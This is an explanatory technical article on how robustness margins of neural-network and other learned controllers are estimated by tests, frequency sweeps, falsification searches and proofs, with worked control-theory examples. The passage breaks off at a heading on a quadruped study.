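# Tested and certified robustness margins for learned controllers

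## What a robustness margin is and how it can be estimated

A robustness margin measures how far a control system can change before it stops working. Controllers keep aircraft level, ships on course and robot arms steady. Engineers design them from equations that describe the machine only approximately, and the margin is the allowance for the difference. Textbook formulas give the margin for traditional controllers in a few lines, but they mostly don't apply to controllers produced by machine learning. For those, engineers can either run the system under worse and worse conditions until it fails, or prove a theorem about a mathematical model of it. People call both results "margins", though they are quite different kinds of claim. It is also far from clear when tests can support a guarantee about a real machine that behaves in ways its model leaves out.

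### The feedback loop and how it goes unstable

An underwater vehicle, for example, may have to hold a compass heading. A sensor measures the heading, and the controller subtracts the measurement from the desired heading and turns the difference (the error) into a rudder command. The rudder turns the vehicle, and the sensor measures the heading again. The vehicle in this loop is the plant, the general term for the physical system under control. The nominal model is the set of equations the designer uses to describe the plant before allowing for any inaccuracy in them.

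Corrections take time to have an effect. If they come too late or too strongly, the vehicle is still turning when it passes the right heading, the next command has to be bigger and in the other direction, and the swings grow, making the loop unstable. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Stability* defines a system as stable if its output stays bounded for every bounded input. For linear systems, where doubling the input doubles the output, stability does not depend on the input, so the classical margins take little computation. Once a neural network is in the loop, stability can depend on the input.

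*On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design* (Sarhadi, 2025) lists several ways a model can be wrong: badly estimated parameters, parameters that drift, nonlinearities, and fast dynamics that the designer left out to keep the model simple. Behaviour that the real plant has and the nominal model lacks, such as delay, actuator lag or bending, is called unmodelled dynamics. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) plots the measured responses of many hard disk drives beside the simple model used to design their controllers. The model matches the measurements up to 2 or 3 radians per second (on a rescaled frequency axis). Above that, the drives' responses differ from the model's in both size and timing.

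### Gain, phase and delay margin on one loop

When a sine wave enters a stable linear system, the output settles into a sine wave of the same frequency, with its amplitude scaled and its timing shifted. The system's transfer function gives both changes at every frequency. Setting $s = j\omega$ in it, where $j$ is the square root of −1, gives a complex number whose magnitude is the gain and whose angle is the phase at $\omega$ radians per second. The loop transfer function $L$ describes how a signal changes in one trip around the loop, from a cut at some point, through the controller and plant, and back to the cut.

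Suppose that at some frequency the wave arrives with its original size but half a cycle late, so that $L(j\omega) = -1$. The subtraction that forms the error flips the wave's sign, which cancels the half-cycle delay, so the wave continues at the same size indefinitely. The loop is then on the border between stable and unstable, and the classical margins measure how far a loop is from that border.

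A loop simple enough to do by hand is

$$L(s) = \frac{1}{s(s+1)^2}$$

The factor $1/s$ means that a constant rudder command makes the heading grow steadily, and each factor $1/(s+1)$ is a lag of about one second. Setting $s = j\omega$ gives a gain of $1/(\omega(1+\omega^2))$ and a phase of $-90° - 2\arctan\omega$.

The gain margin is the factor by which the loop gain can change before the loop becomes unstable. The course notes *Stability margins* calculate it from the gain at the frequency where the phase is −180°. Here that happens when $\arctan\omega = 45°$, so $\omega = 1$, and the gain is $1/(1 \times 2) = 0.5$. Doubling the gain brings the loop to the border of instability, so the gain margin is 2, or 6.0 decibels ($20\log_{10} 2$). With an extra gain $K$, the closed loop has the characteristic equation $s^3 + 2s^2 + s + K = 0$. A cubic of this form with positive coefficients is stable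 exactly when the product of the two middle coefficients exceeds the last, which here means $K < 2$ and confirms the margin.

The phase margin is the extra phase lag, in degrees, that the loop tolerates before its phase at the gain crossover, the frequency where the gain is 1, reaches −180°. Solving $\omega^3 + \omega = 1$ gives a crossover at $\omega \approx 0.68$. The phase there is $-90° - 2 \times 34.3° = -158.6°$, so the phase margin is $180° - 158.6° = 21.4°$.

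The delay margin is the longest extra time delay that the loop tolerates. A delay of $\tau$ seconds does not change the amplitude of a sine wave of frequency $\omega$, but delays its phase by $\omega\tau$ radians. The delay margin is therefore the phase margin, 21.4° or 0.373 radians, divided by the crossover frequency, which gives $0.373/0.68$, or about 0.55 seconds. In a loop with a crossover a hundred times faster, the same phase margin would leave a delay margin of only 5.5 milliseconds, and a slow onboard computer could add that much delay by itself. Sarhadi warns that loops with acceptable gain and phase margins can have a poor delay margin.

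Seiler and colleagues give ±6 decibels of gain and 45° of phase as typical margin requirements. The loop in the worked example barely meets the gain requirement and has less than half the required phase margin.

Each of these margins also holds only if nothing else in the loop changes. If the gain in the worked example rises by a factor of 1.4, well inside its margin of 2, the remaining phase margin is about 10.7° and the delay margin drops from 0.55 to 0.22 seconds. Real plants differ from their models in gain and phase at once, so the disk margin lets both change together. Seiler and colleagues construct a loop with a phase margin of 45° and an upper gain margin of 2.1 that a small combined change destabilises. They note that hand-designed controllers had too few adjustable parameters to develop this weakness. An optimiser working over a rich class of controllers can improve both classical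 margins while making the loop more fragile to combined changes. The same could happen with neural networks, which are among the richest classes of controller.

### What changes when the controller is a neural network

A learned controller is a controller, usually a neural network, whose parameters come from training rather than analytic design. Sarhadi compares six controllers for steering REMUS, an autonomous underwater vehicle, and one of them is learned. It was trained with DDPG, a reinforcement-learning method. During training, the network tries out rudder commands and is adjusted to increase its reward, which is higher for small heading errors and sparing use of the rudder. Tuning this controller took several days.

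A neural network has no transfer function, because doubling its input does not in general double its output, and a sine wave input need not produce a sine wave output. The methods above therefore cannot be applied. One can still insert an adjustable gain or delay into the loop and test how far it can be changed before the vehicle loses control, but the result is no longer a single number for the loop.

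The gain margin depends on the operating point. For tiny movements, a small network with one input and one output, placed in front of the plant $1/(s(s+1)^2)$, acts like a plain gain equal to its local slope. If the slope at zero error is 1, this is the worked loop again, with a gain margin of 2. If a steady current pushes on the vehicle so that the loop settles at an error where the network's slope is 1.6, the gain margin there is 2/1.6, or 1.25. At an error where the slope is 2.5, the loop is unstable, and a test at zero error would not reveal this. If a designer knows only that the slope stays between two values, the loop must avoid a disk instead of the single point −1, as *Dominance margins for feedback systems* (2019) describes for loops with one nonlinear element.

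The margin also depends on signal size. A rudder has end stops, and once the command reaches them, a larger error produces no more rudder. The effective gain of the loop therefore falls as the swings get larger. Lowering the gain never destabilises the worked loop, but it can destabilise a vehicle that tips over without active control.

A margin can also depend on the controller's memory. Some networks carry an internal state from one moment to the next, and others receive a window of past measurements. Two trials that start with the vehicle at the same position and speed can then end differently because the controller received different measurements in the minute before. A margin estimated from trials that all begin at rest may not hold in the middle of a rough stretch.

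Sarhadi's simulations show how much the conditions can matter. He ran a mild test, a small turn with the nominal model, and a harsh one, a 20° turn with limits on the rudder's angle and speed, an extra oscillatory element that the nominal model lacks, a disturbance and sensor noise. The learned controller's gain margin fell from 31.5 to 18.04, while its delay margin stayed at 0.41 seconds. A proportional-derivative controller, a classical formula with two parameters, had a gain margin of 69.55 in the mild test and went unstable in the harsh one. A gentler controller of the same type survived, but its gain margin went from 71.00 to 3.52. (Sarhadi defines gain margin in decibels, though his result tables give bare numbers.)

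Ranking the controllers by gain margin in the mild test would have put the learned one behind both classical ones, but in the harsh test it had the highest gain margin of the five controllers in the table. These results are weak evidence about learned controllers in general, because they cover one simulated vehicle and one trained network, with a single figure per controller and test. They are better evidence that a margin means little without the conditions it was measured under. Linear controllers can have the same problem, since the one that failed is linear, and adding one parameter to compensate for the rudder limits was enough to keep it stable.

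### Region of attraction

Gain, phase and delay margins measure how much a loop can change before it becomes unstable. A nonlinear loop can also fail without any such change if a disturbance pushes its state too far from equilibrium. The region of attraction, which is the set of starting states from which the loop returns to its equilibrium, measures robustness to this kind of failure. For a stable linear loop, the region includes every state, so classical margin analysis can ignore it.

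A one-variable example shows the difference. The plant is $\dot{x} = x + u$, so without control the state moves away from zero at a rate equal to its distance from zero. The controller commands $u = -2x$ through an actuator that can deliver at most 1 in either direction. Near zero, the closed loop follows $\dot{x} = -x$ and the state settles at zero. At $x = 0.9$ the actuator is at its limit, the rate is $0.9 - 1 = -0.1$, and the state slowly returns to zero. At $x = 1.1$ the rate is $+0.1$ and the state grows without bound. The region of attraction is the interval between −1 and 1.

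If the controller's gain is multiplied by a thousand, the loop is still stable near zero, and the region of attraction is still −1 to 1 because the actuator sets it. The loop has an infinite upper gain margin, but its state does not return to zero after a push of size 1.1. Reporting only the gain margin leaves out how large a push the loop can recover from, which matters most for a vehicle in rough water.

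The region, like the other margins, depends on the plant. If the real plant is a quarter more unstable than the model, $\dot{x} = 1.25x + u$, the region shrinks to ±0.8, and the controller can't recover from a state of 0.9, even though that state is inside the region calculated from the model.

### What a failure, a pass and a proof each establish

The true gain margin of a loop is the largest factor k such that the loop works when its gain is multiplied by any factor from 1 to k, in all the conditions its operator cares about. Nobody can observe it directly for a learned controller on a real machine, but people can bound it.

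A failure puts an upper bound on the robustness margin. If the vehicle loses control at three times the normal gain, the true margin is at most 3. One trial is enough and no model is needed, provided that the gain caused the failure rather than another fault, such as a loose cable.

Strictly, a passed test shows only that this trial passed. The worked loop at a gain of 2.05 is past its margin and therefore unstable, but its oscillation grows by only about half a percent per second and takes some 140 seconds, around 22 swings, to double. In a 20-second trial it would grow by about a tenth, and an engineer could reasonably record the loop as stable. A longer trial would reveal this instability but could still miss failures that appear only with a different starting state, disturbance or history of the network's memory. A pass at a gain of 3 also does not show that the loop is stable at 2, because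 some loops lose stability as the gain rises and then regain it, as *Stability margins* points out for loops with several crossover frequencies. Drawing a broader conclusion from many passes requires statistical assumptions about how the trials were chosen.

A certificate gives a lower bound on the margin. It is a proof that the loop stays stable for every plant in a stated set around the nominal model, called the uncertainty set. Seiler and colleagues give an example of a loop whose true gain margin is 3.6 and true phase margin is 29.1°. The proof based on the disk margin guarantees at least 1.59 and 25.8°. If an engineer tested that loop and saw it fail at a gain of 4, the proof and the test together would place the gain margin between 1.59 and 4, a wide range that contains the true value.

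The figure of 1.59 is low because the guarantee also covers simultaneous changes of gain and phase, not because the proof is loose. Seiler and colleagues compute one such change exactly at the edge of the guarantee, where a gain increase of about 23 percent together with about 23° of lag puts the loop on the border of instability. Either change alone is well within the classical margins. A certificate can therefore look pessimistic beside a test, because it covers combinations that were not tested.

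Further testing can lower the upper bound by finding a failure at a smaller change. A better proof can raise the lower bound, but passing more tests cannot. Strictly speaking, a loop that has passed ten thousand trials but has no certificate has no lower bound.

### Hardware trials, simulation trials and proofs

The true margin lies between the two bounds only if both bounds concern the same system, and quite often they don't.

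A hardware trial tests the actual plant, including unmodelled dynamics that nobody knows about, such as battery sag, play in the rudder linkage or computer delay under load. The result applies only to the plant as it was that day. The same vehicle with a heavier payload, or the next one off the production line, is a different plant. Trials to failure also break equipment. A gentler option for a loop that is close to linear is to read the gain margin off a measured frequency response, which engineers can do without first identifying a model, according to a textbook chapter from Toronto Metropolitan University. With a neural network in the loop, such a reading holds only near one operating point and for small signals.

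Simulation trials can be run by the thousand, and a crash does no damage. But a simulated plant contains only what somebody coded, so dynamics that nobody has thought of are missing from every run. The oscillatory element in Sarhadi's harsh test was missing from the nominal model, yet he had to know its equation to simulate it. A failure in simulation therefore bounds the margin of the simulated loop, and the real vehicle may fail earlier or later. Hardware-in-the-loop simulation partly remedies this by running real components against a simulated plant. With the real flight computer in the loop, its delays are real, but the bending of the hull is still simulated. According to Sarhadi, experienced engineers raise the gain by 6 decibels or more in such set-ups as an acceptance test, including for nonlinear systems.

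A proof covers infinitely many plants at once, along with every starting state and disturbance its assumptions allow. It cannot establish that the real vehicle belongs to the uncertainty set; only measurements can provide evidence of that. If a certificate gives a gain margin of at least 1.5 and the vehicle then loses control at 1.3, the theorem is still true. Either the vehicle was outside the set, or the trial broke some other assumption of the proof.

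## Tests that raise gain or delay until the loop fails

An engineer can insert a gain or delay into a loop and increase it until the loop goes unstable. Both tests work as well for a neural network as for a two-parameter formula, because neither needs equations for the plant or access to the controller's internals. Shin, He and Tsourdos (2019) ran both on a simulated missile autopilot in *A Domain-Knowledge-Aided Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Flight Control Design*, and their procedure converts the results into the usual decibels and degrees.

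### The procedure, checked on the worked loop

1. Insert a gain $k$ between the controller and the actuator. Start at $k = 1$ and raise it in small steps until the loop goes unstable.
2. Convert that value of $k$ to decibels: $GM = 20\log_{10} k$.
3. Set $k$ back to 1, insert a time delay $\Delta t$ in the same place, and lengthen it until the loop goes unstable.
4. Read off the frequency $f$ of the resulting oscillation, in cycles per second.
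5. Convert the delay to degrees: $PM = 360 f \Delta t$.

The last formula is the earlier relation between delay margin and phase margin, written in degrees and cycles per second.

On the loop $L(s) = 1/(s(s+1)^2)$ from the previous section, the gain test ends at $k = 2$, or 6.0 decibels, with the heading swinging once every 6.3 seconds. The delay test ends at $\Delta t = 0.547$ seconds with one swing every 9.2 seconds, so $f = 0.1086$ and

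$$PM = 360 \times 0.1086 \times 0.547 = 21.4°$$

This matches the phase margin from the transfer function. The frequency has to come from the delay test, where the loop oscillates at its gain crossover. Using the faster oscillation from the gain test would give 31.3° and overstate the margin by almost half.

A digital controller can usually add delay only in whole sampling periods, which limits the resolution of the test. Shin and colleagues use a period of 0.01 seconds, so in a loop that oscillates twice a second, each extra period of delay adds 7.2° of phase lag.

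### One network, several gain margins

In a linear loop, the test result does not depend on the size of the swings. It can depend on their size if the same plant is controlled by a network whose command equals the error between −1 and 1 and stays at its limit beyond that. Engineers approximate the effect of such a limit with the describing function, the ratio of the sine-wave part of the output to the sine-wave input. This ratio is 1 for errors swinging between −1 and 1 but falls to 0.61 for errors swinging between −2 and 2, so the network acts like a weaker gain when the swings are larger.

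With an inserted gain of 2.5 after the network, a small error grows at first. By the time the swings reach about ±1.5, the ratio has dropped to 0.8, which brings the effective gain back to 2, and the swings continue at that size indefinitely. Whether the loop has failed depends on the tester's rule. If the swings must die out, the gain margin is 2 (6.0 dB). If only an error above 2 counts as a failure, the loop passes until $k$ reaches about 3.3 (10.3 dB).

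The result also depends on where the tester inserts the gain. If the gain comes before the network, the network still limits its own output, and the swings never exceed about 0.64 however high $k$ goes. If only an error above 2 counts as a failure, this loop would have an infinite gain margin. A gain margin for a saturating network therefore means little unless the tester also reports the starting error, the failure rule and where the gain was inserted.

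Large deviations from equilibrium can also destabilize a loop that tolerates small ones. Ren and Quan (2024), in *State-Compensation-Linearization-Based Stability Margin Analysis for a Class of Nonlinear Systems*, simulate a plant with a squared term in its equations, under a controller designed for the linear approximation near equilibrium. Classical analysis gives infinite gain and phase margins. The loop settles when both state variables start at 3 but diverges when both start at 4, even with no added gain or delay.

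### The 2019 missile autopilot

Shin and colleagues train a network to set the four gains of a missile's autopilot rather than command the fins directly. The autopilot has a standard three-loop structure that feeds back the pitch rate and sideways acceleration, and the network sets its gains from the angle of attack, Mach number and height. The researchers' first attempts to learn fin commands from scratch worked poorly. They blame the airframe, which is statically unstable, meaning that a small change in the nose angle tends to grow without active control.

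Shin and colleagues trained the autopilot with DDPG, the method also used for Sarhadi's underwater vehicle controller. Each episode started from a random point in the flight envelope, between 6 and 14 kilometres in height and between Mach 2 and Mach 4, and the autopilot had to follow a step command of 100 metres per second squared. For the margin tests, they inserted the gain and the delay before the fin actuator. They tried various points in the envelope, found similar results, and published those at 6, 8 and 10 kilometres. They compared the margins with the usual flight control thresholds of 6 decibels of gain and 45° of phase, and concluded that the autopilot meets both. They plot the results but give no numerical values for the margins.

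All these tests were simulations, and the three published points leave much of the flight envelope untested. None is in the upper half of the height range, though the air at 14 kilometres is only a little over half as dense as at 10, and the turning moment from the fins is proportional to density. Speed could matter even more. In the paper's equation for the pitching moment, the coefficient for small angles of attack is $2.922(-7 + 8M/3)$, where $M$ is the Mach number. It is about −4.9 at Mach 2 and +10.7 at Mach 4, and changes sign at Mach 2.625. So at small angles, the airframe is stable at the slow end of the envelope and unstable at the fast end. The Mach number drifts during each margin test, but testing at three points chosen by height doesn't check this change systematically.

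The tests also change one thing at a time. In separate simulations, Shin and colleagues varied the aerodynamic coefficients at random by up to 40 percent, and the autopilot still tracked its commands well. They do not report combining those errors with an inserted gain or delay. If the fins are 40 percent more effective than modeled, the loop gain is multiplied by 1.4. In the worked loop, that factor alone cut the delay margin from 0.55 to 0.22 seconds.

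The basic test has changed little since, and Sarhadi's 2025 comparison of controllers also uses it. He adds a guideline that the loop should tolerate an extra delay of around 10 percent of its rise time, the time the output takes to reach its target. In his mild test, the learned controller met this guideline, with a delay margin of 0.41 seconds against a recommended 0.11. The proportional-derivative controller that later went unstable fell short, with 0.22 seconds against 0.28, but so did the gentler one that survived, with 0.26 against 0.87.

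### When two things change at once

A much older study shows how badly tests that change one thing at a time can mislead. *Robustness Enhancement of Neurocontroller and State Estimator* (Troudet, 1993) compared two neural controllers for a simulated fighter aircraft. Both controlled its speed and pitch rate through the fuel flow and a swivelling engine nozzle. The older controller was trained on the nominal aircraft model with delays in the loop. For the newer one, Troudet also varied the model's parameters during training.

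With an extra delay of 40 milliseconds, both controllers performed satisfactorily, and with longer delays the older one tracked better. They performed comparably when the gain on both outputs was doubled, and the newer one settled faster at a gain of 0.55. These tests suggested no big difference between the two. Troudet then randomly changed all the entries of the model's matrices at once, by up to 50 percent. In 20 such trials, the older controller, which had done better with long delays, was unstable every time, and the newer one was unstable once. The newer controller had an advantage because its training included similar variations.

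A spinning satellite is the textbook case, and it is simple enough to work by hand. NASA's *Multi-loop Disk Margins* (2025), a workshop lecture, traces it to a 1978 conference paper, Doyle (1979), in *Robustness of multiloop linear feedback systems*, which extended stability margins from single loops to systems with several. The simplified satellite has two control inputs and two measurements:

$$\dot{x} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & a \\ -a & 0 \end{bmatrix} x + u, \qquad y = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & a \\ -a & 1 \end{bmatrix} x, \qquad a = 10$$

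The controller feeds each measurement straight back with its sign reversed, so $u = -y$. To test it, multiply the first command by $f_1$ and the second by $f_2$. The closed loop then has the characteristic equation

$$s^2 + (f_1 + f_2)s + f_1 f_2 + 100(1 - f_1)(1 - f_2) = 0$$

and it is stable exactly when the coefficient of $s$ and the constant term are both positive.

Testing the first channel alone means holding $f_2$ at 1. The last product then vanishes, the constant term becomes $f_1$, and the loop is stable for every positive gain. The same is true of the second channel. Each loop also has a phase margin of 90°, so the system looks exceptionally robust in single-loop tests.

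Now raise one gain by 10 percent and lower the other by 10 percent. The constant term becomes

$$1.1 \times 0.9 + 100 \times (-0.1) \times 0.1 = 1 - 101 \times 0.01 = -0.01$$

and the loop is unstable. Opposite changes of 9.95 percent are enough to reach the border. Raising both gains together would not reveal the problem, because the constant term is then $f^2 + 100(1-f)^2$, which is positive for every $f$. The weakness appears only when the gains move in opposite directions.

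One version of the disk margin allows the gain and phase of every channel to change independently. NASA calculates that the satellite tolerates gains between 0.905 and 1.105 in each channel, which is less than 1 decibel either way, and phase changes of up to 5.7°. A common rule of thumb is to require 6 decibels and 37° in all channels at once, though NASA notes that large systems often cannot meet it.

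Few real systems are as fragile as the satellite, but milder forms of the problem are common. Many vehicles have a fast inner loop inside a slower outer one. In NASA's example of such a system, the inner loop responds at 30 radians per second and the outer at 5. The guaranteed phase margin is about 63° when either loop is tested alone and 46° when both are changed together. Speeding up the outer loop to 15 radians per second reduces the single-loop margins to 43° and 34°, and the joint margin to 21°. A learned controller on top of a conventional inner loop has the same arrangement.

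The obvious remedy is to change several channels at once, in both directions, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Testing two channels at a high and a low gain gives four combinations, two of which are unstable for the satellite. A robot with 12 motors has 4,096 combinations, which would take over 11 hours to test at ten seconds each. If the engineer has a linearised model of the loop, software can compute the smallest combined change that destabilises it, and NASA suggests trying that change in a detailed nonlinear simulation. This replaces thousands of trials with a few, provided the linearised model is roughly right.

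### Using the test during training

The examples so far test a finished controller. In *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization*, Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019) measured margins during training and used them to choose the next controller to try. Their plant was the Quanser Qube Servo 2, a small commercial Furuta pendulum, in which a motor-driven horizontal arm carries a pendulum at its end that the controller has to balance upright. The controller was a linear formula rather than a neural network, with four learned numbers, one for each of the two angles and two angular velocities.

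They estimated each candidate controller's performance from its average reward over ten runs. To estimate the margin, they started the pendulum near upright, applied a given delay or gain, and ran it for five seconds. A run passed if the arm stayed within 8° of its target and the pendulum within 4° of its target during the last second. A delay or gain counted as stable only if all five of its runs passed.

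They used binary search to save trials. They tested a value in the middle of the range, discarded the half that the result ruled out, and repeated. With 16 possible delays, this takes about four steps instead of 16. The search can miss a failure if the loop regains stability at a higher gain.

Each candidate had two scores, which often conflict because a controller that performs very well under normal conditions may be fragile. Turchetta and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation to explore the trade-off. A statistical model predicts both scores for untried controllers and estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. The algorithm then tries the controller with the largest expected improvement to the Pareto front, the set of controllers that no other controller beats on both scores. The user picks a controller from this set, and the researchers chose one near the bend in the curve.

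They trained five controllers with each of three methods in simulation, allowing 200 candidates per controller, and then ran each one five times on the real pendulum in four conditions. A run failed if the pendulum tipped more than 20° from upright. The failure rates, each from 25 runs, were:

| Condition on hardware | Trained for performance only | Performance and delay margin | Performance and lower gain margin |
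|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged pendulum | 80% | 32% | 0% |
| Noise on the motor voltage | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Noise on the angle readings | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Pendulum 2 grams heavier | 100% | 84% | 0% |

The lower gain margin measures how far the commands can shrink before the pendulum falls. Training for it worked far better than training for the delay margin. Turchetta and colleagues suggest this may be because estimates of the gain margin are less noisy. A controller chosen for its tolerance of delay could evidently fail after a small change in mass.

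They also trained two controllers directly on the pendulum, one for performance only and one for performance and lower gain margin, with 70 candidates each. With 5 extra grams on the pendulum, neither controller failed. With 9 extra grams, or with 10 extra grams and 8 extra centimetres of length, the controller trained for performance only failed all five runs and the other failed none. With 5 extra grams plus noise, neither failed, but the controller trained for both had the lower average reward, so the paper's claim that it is consistently better is a little too strong. The hardware comparison is also weak evidence about the methods because it tests only one controller per method. The simulation-trained results are more convincing because they cover five controllers per method and the difference is large.

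These results support using the measured margin to choose between controllers, but they do not show that it is accurate. Turchetta and colleagues say their estimate has no formal guarantee on its error. They also caution that gain and delay margins may not fully describe robustness, even though their pendulum is only mildly nonlinear.

### Measuring the margin without losing stability

A frequency sweep gives similar information without destabilizing the loop. The engineer adds a small sine wave at one point in the loop and compares the signal just after that point with the signal that comes back around to it. This gives the loop's gain and phase at that frequency, and repeating the test at many frequencies traces out the loop transfer function.

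A sweep of the worked loop would measure the gain of 0.5 at 1 radian per second and the phase margin of 21.4° at 0.68 radians per second, the same values the transfer function gave. The sweep never brings the loop close to failing, and averaging over many cycles removes much of the sensor noise.

A sweep describes the loop only at the signal size used. For the saturating network from earlier, a sweep that keeps the error within ±1 gives a gain margin of 2, and one that lets it reach ±2 gives about 3.3. Repeating the sweep at several amplitudes and operating points helps, but the results are still local measurements.

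Ren and Quan try to get from sweeps to a margin for the whole nonlinear system. Their controller treats the plant's state as the sum of two parts. One follows a linear model and the other contains the nonlinearity, which the controller compensates for. Without any inserted gain or delay, the linear part evolves independently of the other. A changed gain at the actuator makes each part disturb the other. By the small-gain theorem, the combination stays stable if a disturbance shrinks each time it passes through both parts. Part of that shrinkage comes from the controller's equations, as a constant $k_l$ that bounds how strongly the nonlinear part's controller reacts to the linear part. The rest comes from a sweep, as the largest measured amplification $\|G_0B\|$. The permitted change in gain is then about

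$$\gamma_{\max} \approx \frac{1}{k_l \|G_0B\|}$$

unless the linear part on its own has a smaller margin.

In the first simulated example, the sweep gave a gain margin of 0.45, so the gain can be anywhere from 0.55 to 1.45 times its normal value. The theoretical calculation gave 0.428. The delay margin was 0.20 seconds from the sweep and 0.22 from theory. Classical analysis of a standard linear controller on the same plant gave infinite margins. In a two-channel example, the gain margin was 0.19 from the sweep and 0.17 from theory, and both methods gave a delay margin of 0.08 seconds. The swept gain margin was higher than the calculated one in both examples, so it would be unwise to rely on all of it.

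To check the two-channel result, Ren and Quan raised both gains by 19 percent and found that the loop stayed stable. The satellite would also pass this check at any gain, because the check changes both gains in the same direction. A better check would raise one gain and lower the other. The method requires the special controller structure and the constant $k_l$. Ren and Quan did not test it on hardware or with a neural network.

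### Unstable plants, short trials, noise and damage

Shin and colleagues only raise the gain, even though their airframe is statically unstable. For such a plant, too little gain is as dangerous as too much. In the earlier example $\dot{x} = x + u$, with $u = -2x$ and no actuator limit, inserting a gain $k$ gives $\dot{x} = (1 - 2k)x$. Raising $k$ never causes a failure, but the state diverges if $k$ falls below 0.5. A worn motor, a weak battery or unexpectedly thin air can lower the gain. The remedy is to test in both directions, as Troudet did with his gain of 0.55. Sarhadi notes that textbooks often consider only increases in gain.

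Short trials can miss slow failures, as with the worked loop at a gain of 2.05. The spinning satellite with gains of 1.1 and 0.9 fails just as slowly, and it drifts away without oscillating, so a tester watching for growing swings would miss the failure. Turchetta and colleagues found in longer simulations that some controllers with apparently excellent margins were unstable. Optimisation makes this problem worse because it selects for high measured margins, and so tends to favour controllers whose margins have been overestimated. To address this, Turchetta and colleagues gave longer runs to the controllers that looked best, where extra test time is most useful.

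Noise makes test results less reliable near the border. Oscillations die out slowly there, so the effects of successive disturbances build up and can push a stable loop outside the permitted range. An unstable loop can also pass a short run by chance. Requiring five passes out of five, as Turchetta and colleagues do, makes the estimate more cautious, because a loop that passes 80 percent of its runs passes all five only about a third of the time. In a binary search, however, one wrong result sends all later trials into the wrong half of the range. Repeating the trials on both sides of the estimated border afterward is safer, though the number of trials needed to support a given claim has to be worked out statistically.

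The last problem with these tests is that they can damage the hardware. Unlike a missile, a desktop pendulum can fall over hundreds of times. Engineers can run the test in simulation first, cut the power when an angle passes a set limit, or stop at the required margin without looking for the failure. Stopping at the required margin protects the hardware but gives no upper bound on the loop's actual margin.

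A test can also measure how quickly swings die out at safe gains and extrapolate to the gain where they would no longer shrink. In the worked loop, they shrink by about 5.5 percent per second at a gain of 1.5 and 2.6 percent at 1.75. A straight line through those two points reaches zero at a gain of 1.98, close to the true border of 2, and the loop stays stable throughout the test. This works when stability fades gradually. Measurements on small swings do not show whether a larger swing would push an actuator to its limit.

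## Searching simulations for the smallest disturbance that causes failure

Inserting a gain or delay tests a loop only against changes the engineer chose in advance. Real disturbances also vary over time, and several badly timed small pushes can topple a robot that survives one large push. Falsification is an automated search, usually in simulation, for a disturbance that makes the system fail. The search can also cover starting states and changes to the plant.

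### Turning failure into a number

The engineer first has to define failure precisely enough for a computer to recognise it. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of two aircraft that come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. A yes-or-no definition doesn't help a search much, because almost every trial returns "no". The engineer therefore also defines a cost that measures how close each trial came to failure, such as the smallest distance between the aircraft. The search then tries to solve

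$$\min_{d}\; c(d) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |d_t| \le D, \quad |d_t - d_{t-1}| \le r$$

Here $d$ is the sequence of disturbances and $c(d)$ is the cost, scaled so that a negative value means failure. $D$ limits the size of the disturbance, and $r$ limits how much it can change from one time step to the next. The limits are needed because any robot falls if pushed hard enough. To estimate a margin, the engineer lowers $D$ until the search stops finding failures. The smallest $D$ at which the search found a failure is an upper bound on the margin of the simulated loop.

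The worked loop from the earlier sections shows how much timing can matter. Suppose an outside push adds up to $D$ to the rudder command, in either direction, and the vehicle fails if its heading error exceeds 1. A constant push drives the error to a peak of $1.54D$, so it causes failure once $D$ reaches 0.65. A push that reverses every 4.2 seconds, in step with the loop's natural swing, can raise the error to almost $3.69D$, so it can cause failure with $D$ only a little above 0.27. A push redrawn at random every two seconds almost never reverses at the right moments. At $D = 0.3$, it produces errors with a standard deviation of about 0.22, so failure requires an error of about four and a half standard deviations.

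An engineer can calculate the worst disturbance for a linear loop. With a neural network in the loop, the engineer has to search for it, and a badly chosen objective can misdirect the search. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, search for situations in which a simulated ship breaks maritime traffic rules. A rule such as "give way to a ship crossing your path" holds trivially when no ship is crossing, so their search first steers the other ship into an encounter and then tries to make the controller break the rule. The other ship must also obey the rules, so that any violation is the controller's fault.

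### Random, gradient, evolutionary and learned search

Random sampling is the simplest method and works when failures are common, but it can easily miss rare ones. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling, then tested each from random starting poses. The median humanoid fell once in about 110,000 episodes. An engineer could have run tens of thousands of random tests, seen no falls, and wrongly concluded that it never falls.

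Gradient search calculates how the cost changes with each element of the disturbance, then adjusts all the elements to lower the cost. It needs few trials, and researchers also use it to look for counterexamples to certificates. But it requires a simulator with usable derivatives, and it can stop at a local minimum, where no small adjustment helps even though a very different disturbance would cause a failure. If the simulator has no usable derivatives, the engineer can fit a model that has them. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) fits a neural network to the rate of change of the system's state and runs the search on the network.

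Evolutionary search keeps a population of disturbances, discards the less damaging ones and randomly varies the rest. It needs only a score for each trial. *Rigid Body Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes a study in which Azakami and colleagues used this method on simulated legged robots. The disturbances were small changes to the lengths and thicknesses of the robots' body parts, and the search looked for changes that made the robots fall.

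The fourth method trains an adversary, a second neural network that observes the robot and chooses a disturbance at every time step. Reinforcement learning rewards the adversary when the robot fails. This suits long sequences because the network learns a rule for choosing disturbances instead of thousands of separate values. Müller and colleagues note that the training is laborious and must be repeated for each system. Some adversaries also learn when to act. The adversary in *Keep on Going* (2025), which attacks humanoid controllers, is penalized for every step on which it interferes, so it concentrates on the moments when the robot is most vulnerable.

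A controller that performs well in random tests can perform much worse in scenarios found by search. Müller and colleagues trained a ship controller on random scenarios and tested it on 10,000 more. It complied with the rules in 95.7 percent of them, mostly because no encounter took place. In scenarios with an encounter, compliance was 78.3 percent. On 10,000 scenarios produced by searches, compliance fell to 57.6 percent overall and 35.9 percent in scenarios with an encounter. The searches had targeted other controllers, so a search aimed at this one might have found more violations.

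### The ETH Zurich quadruped study

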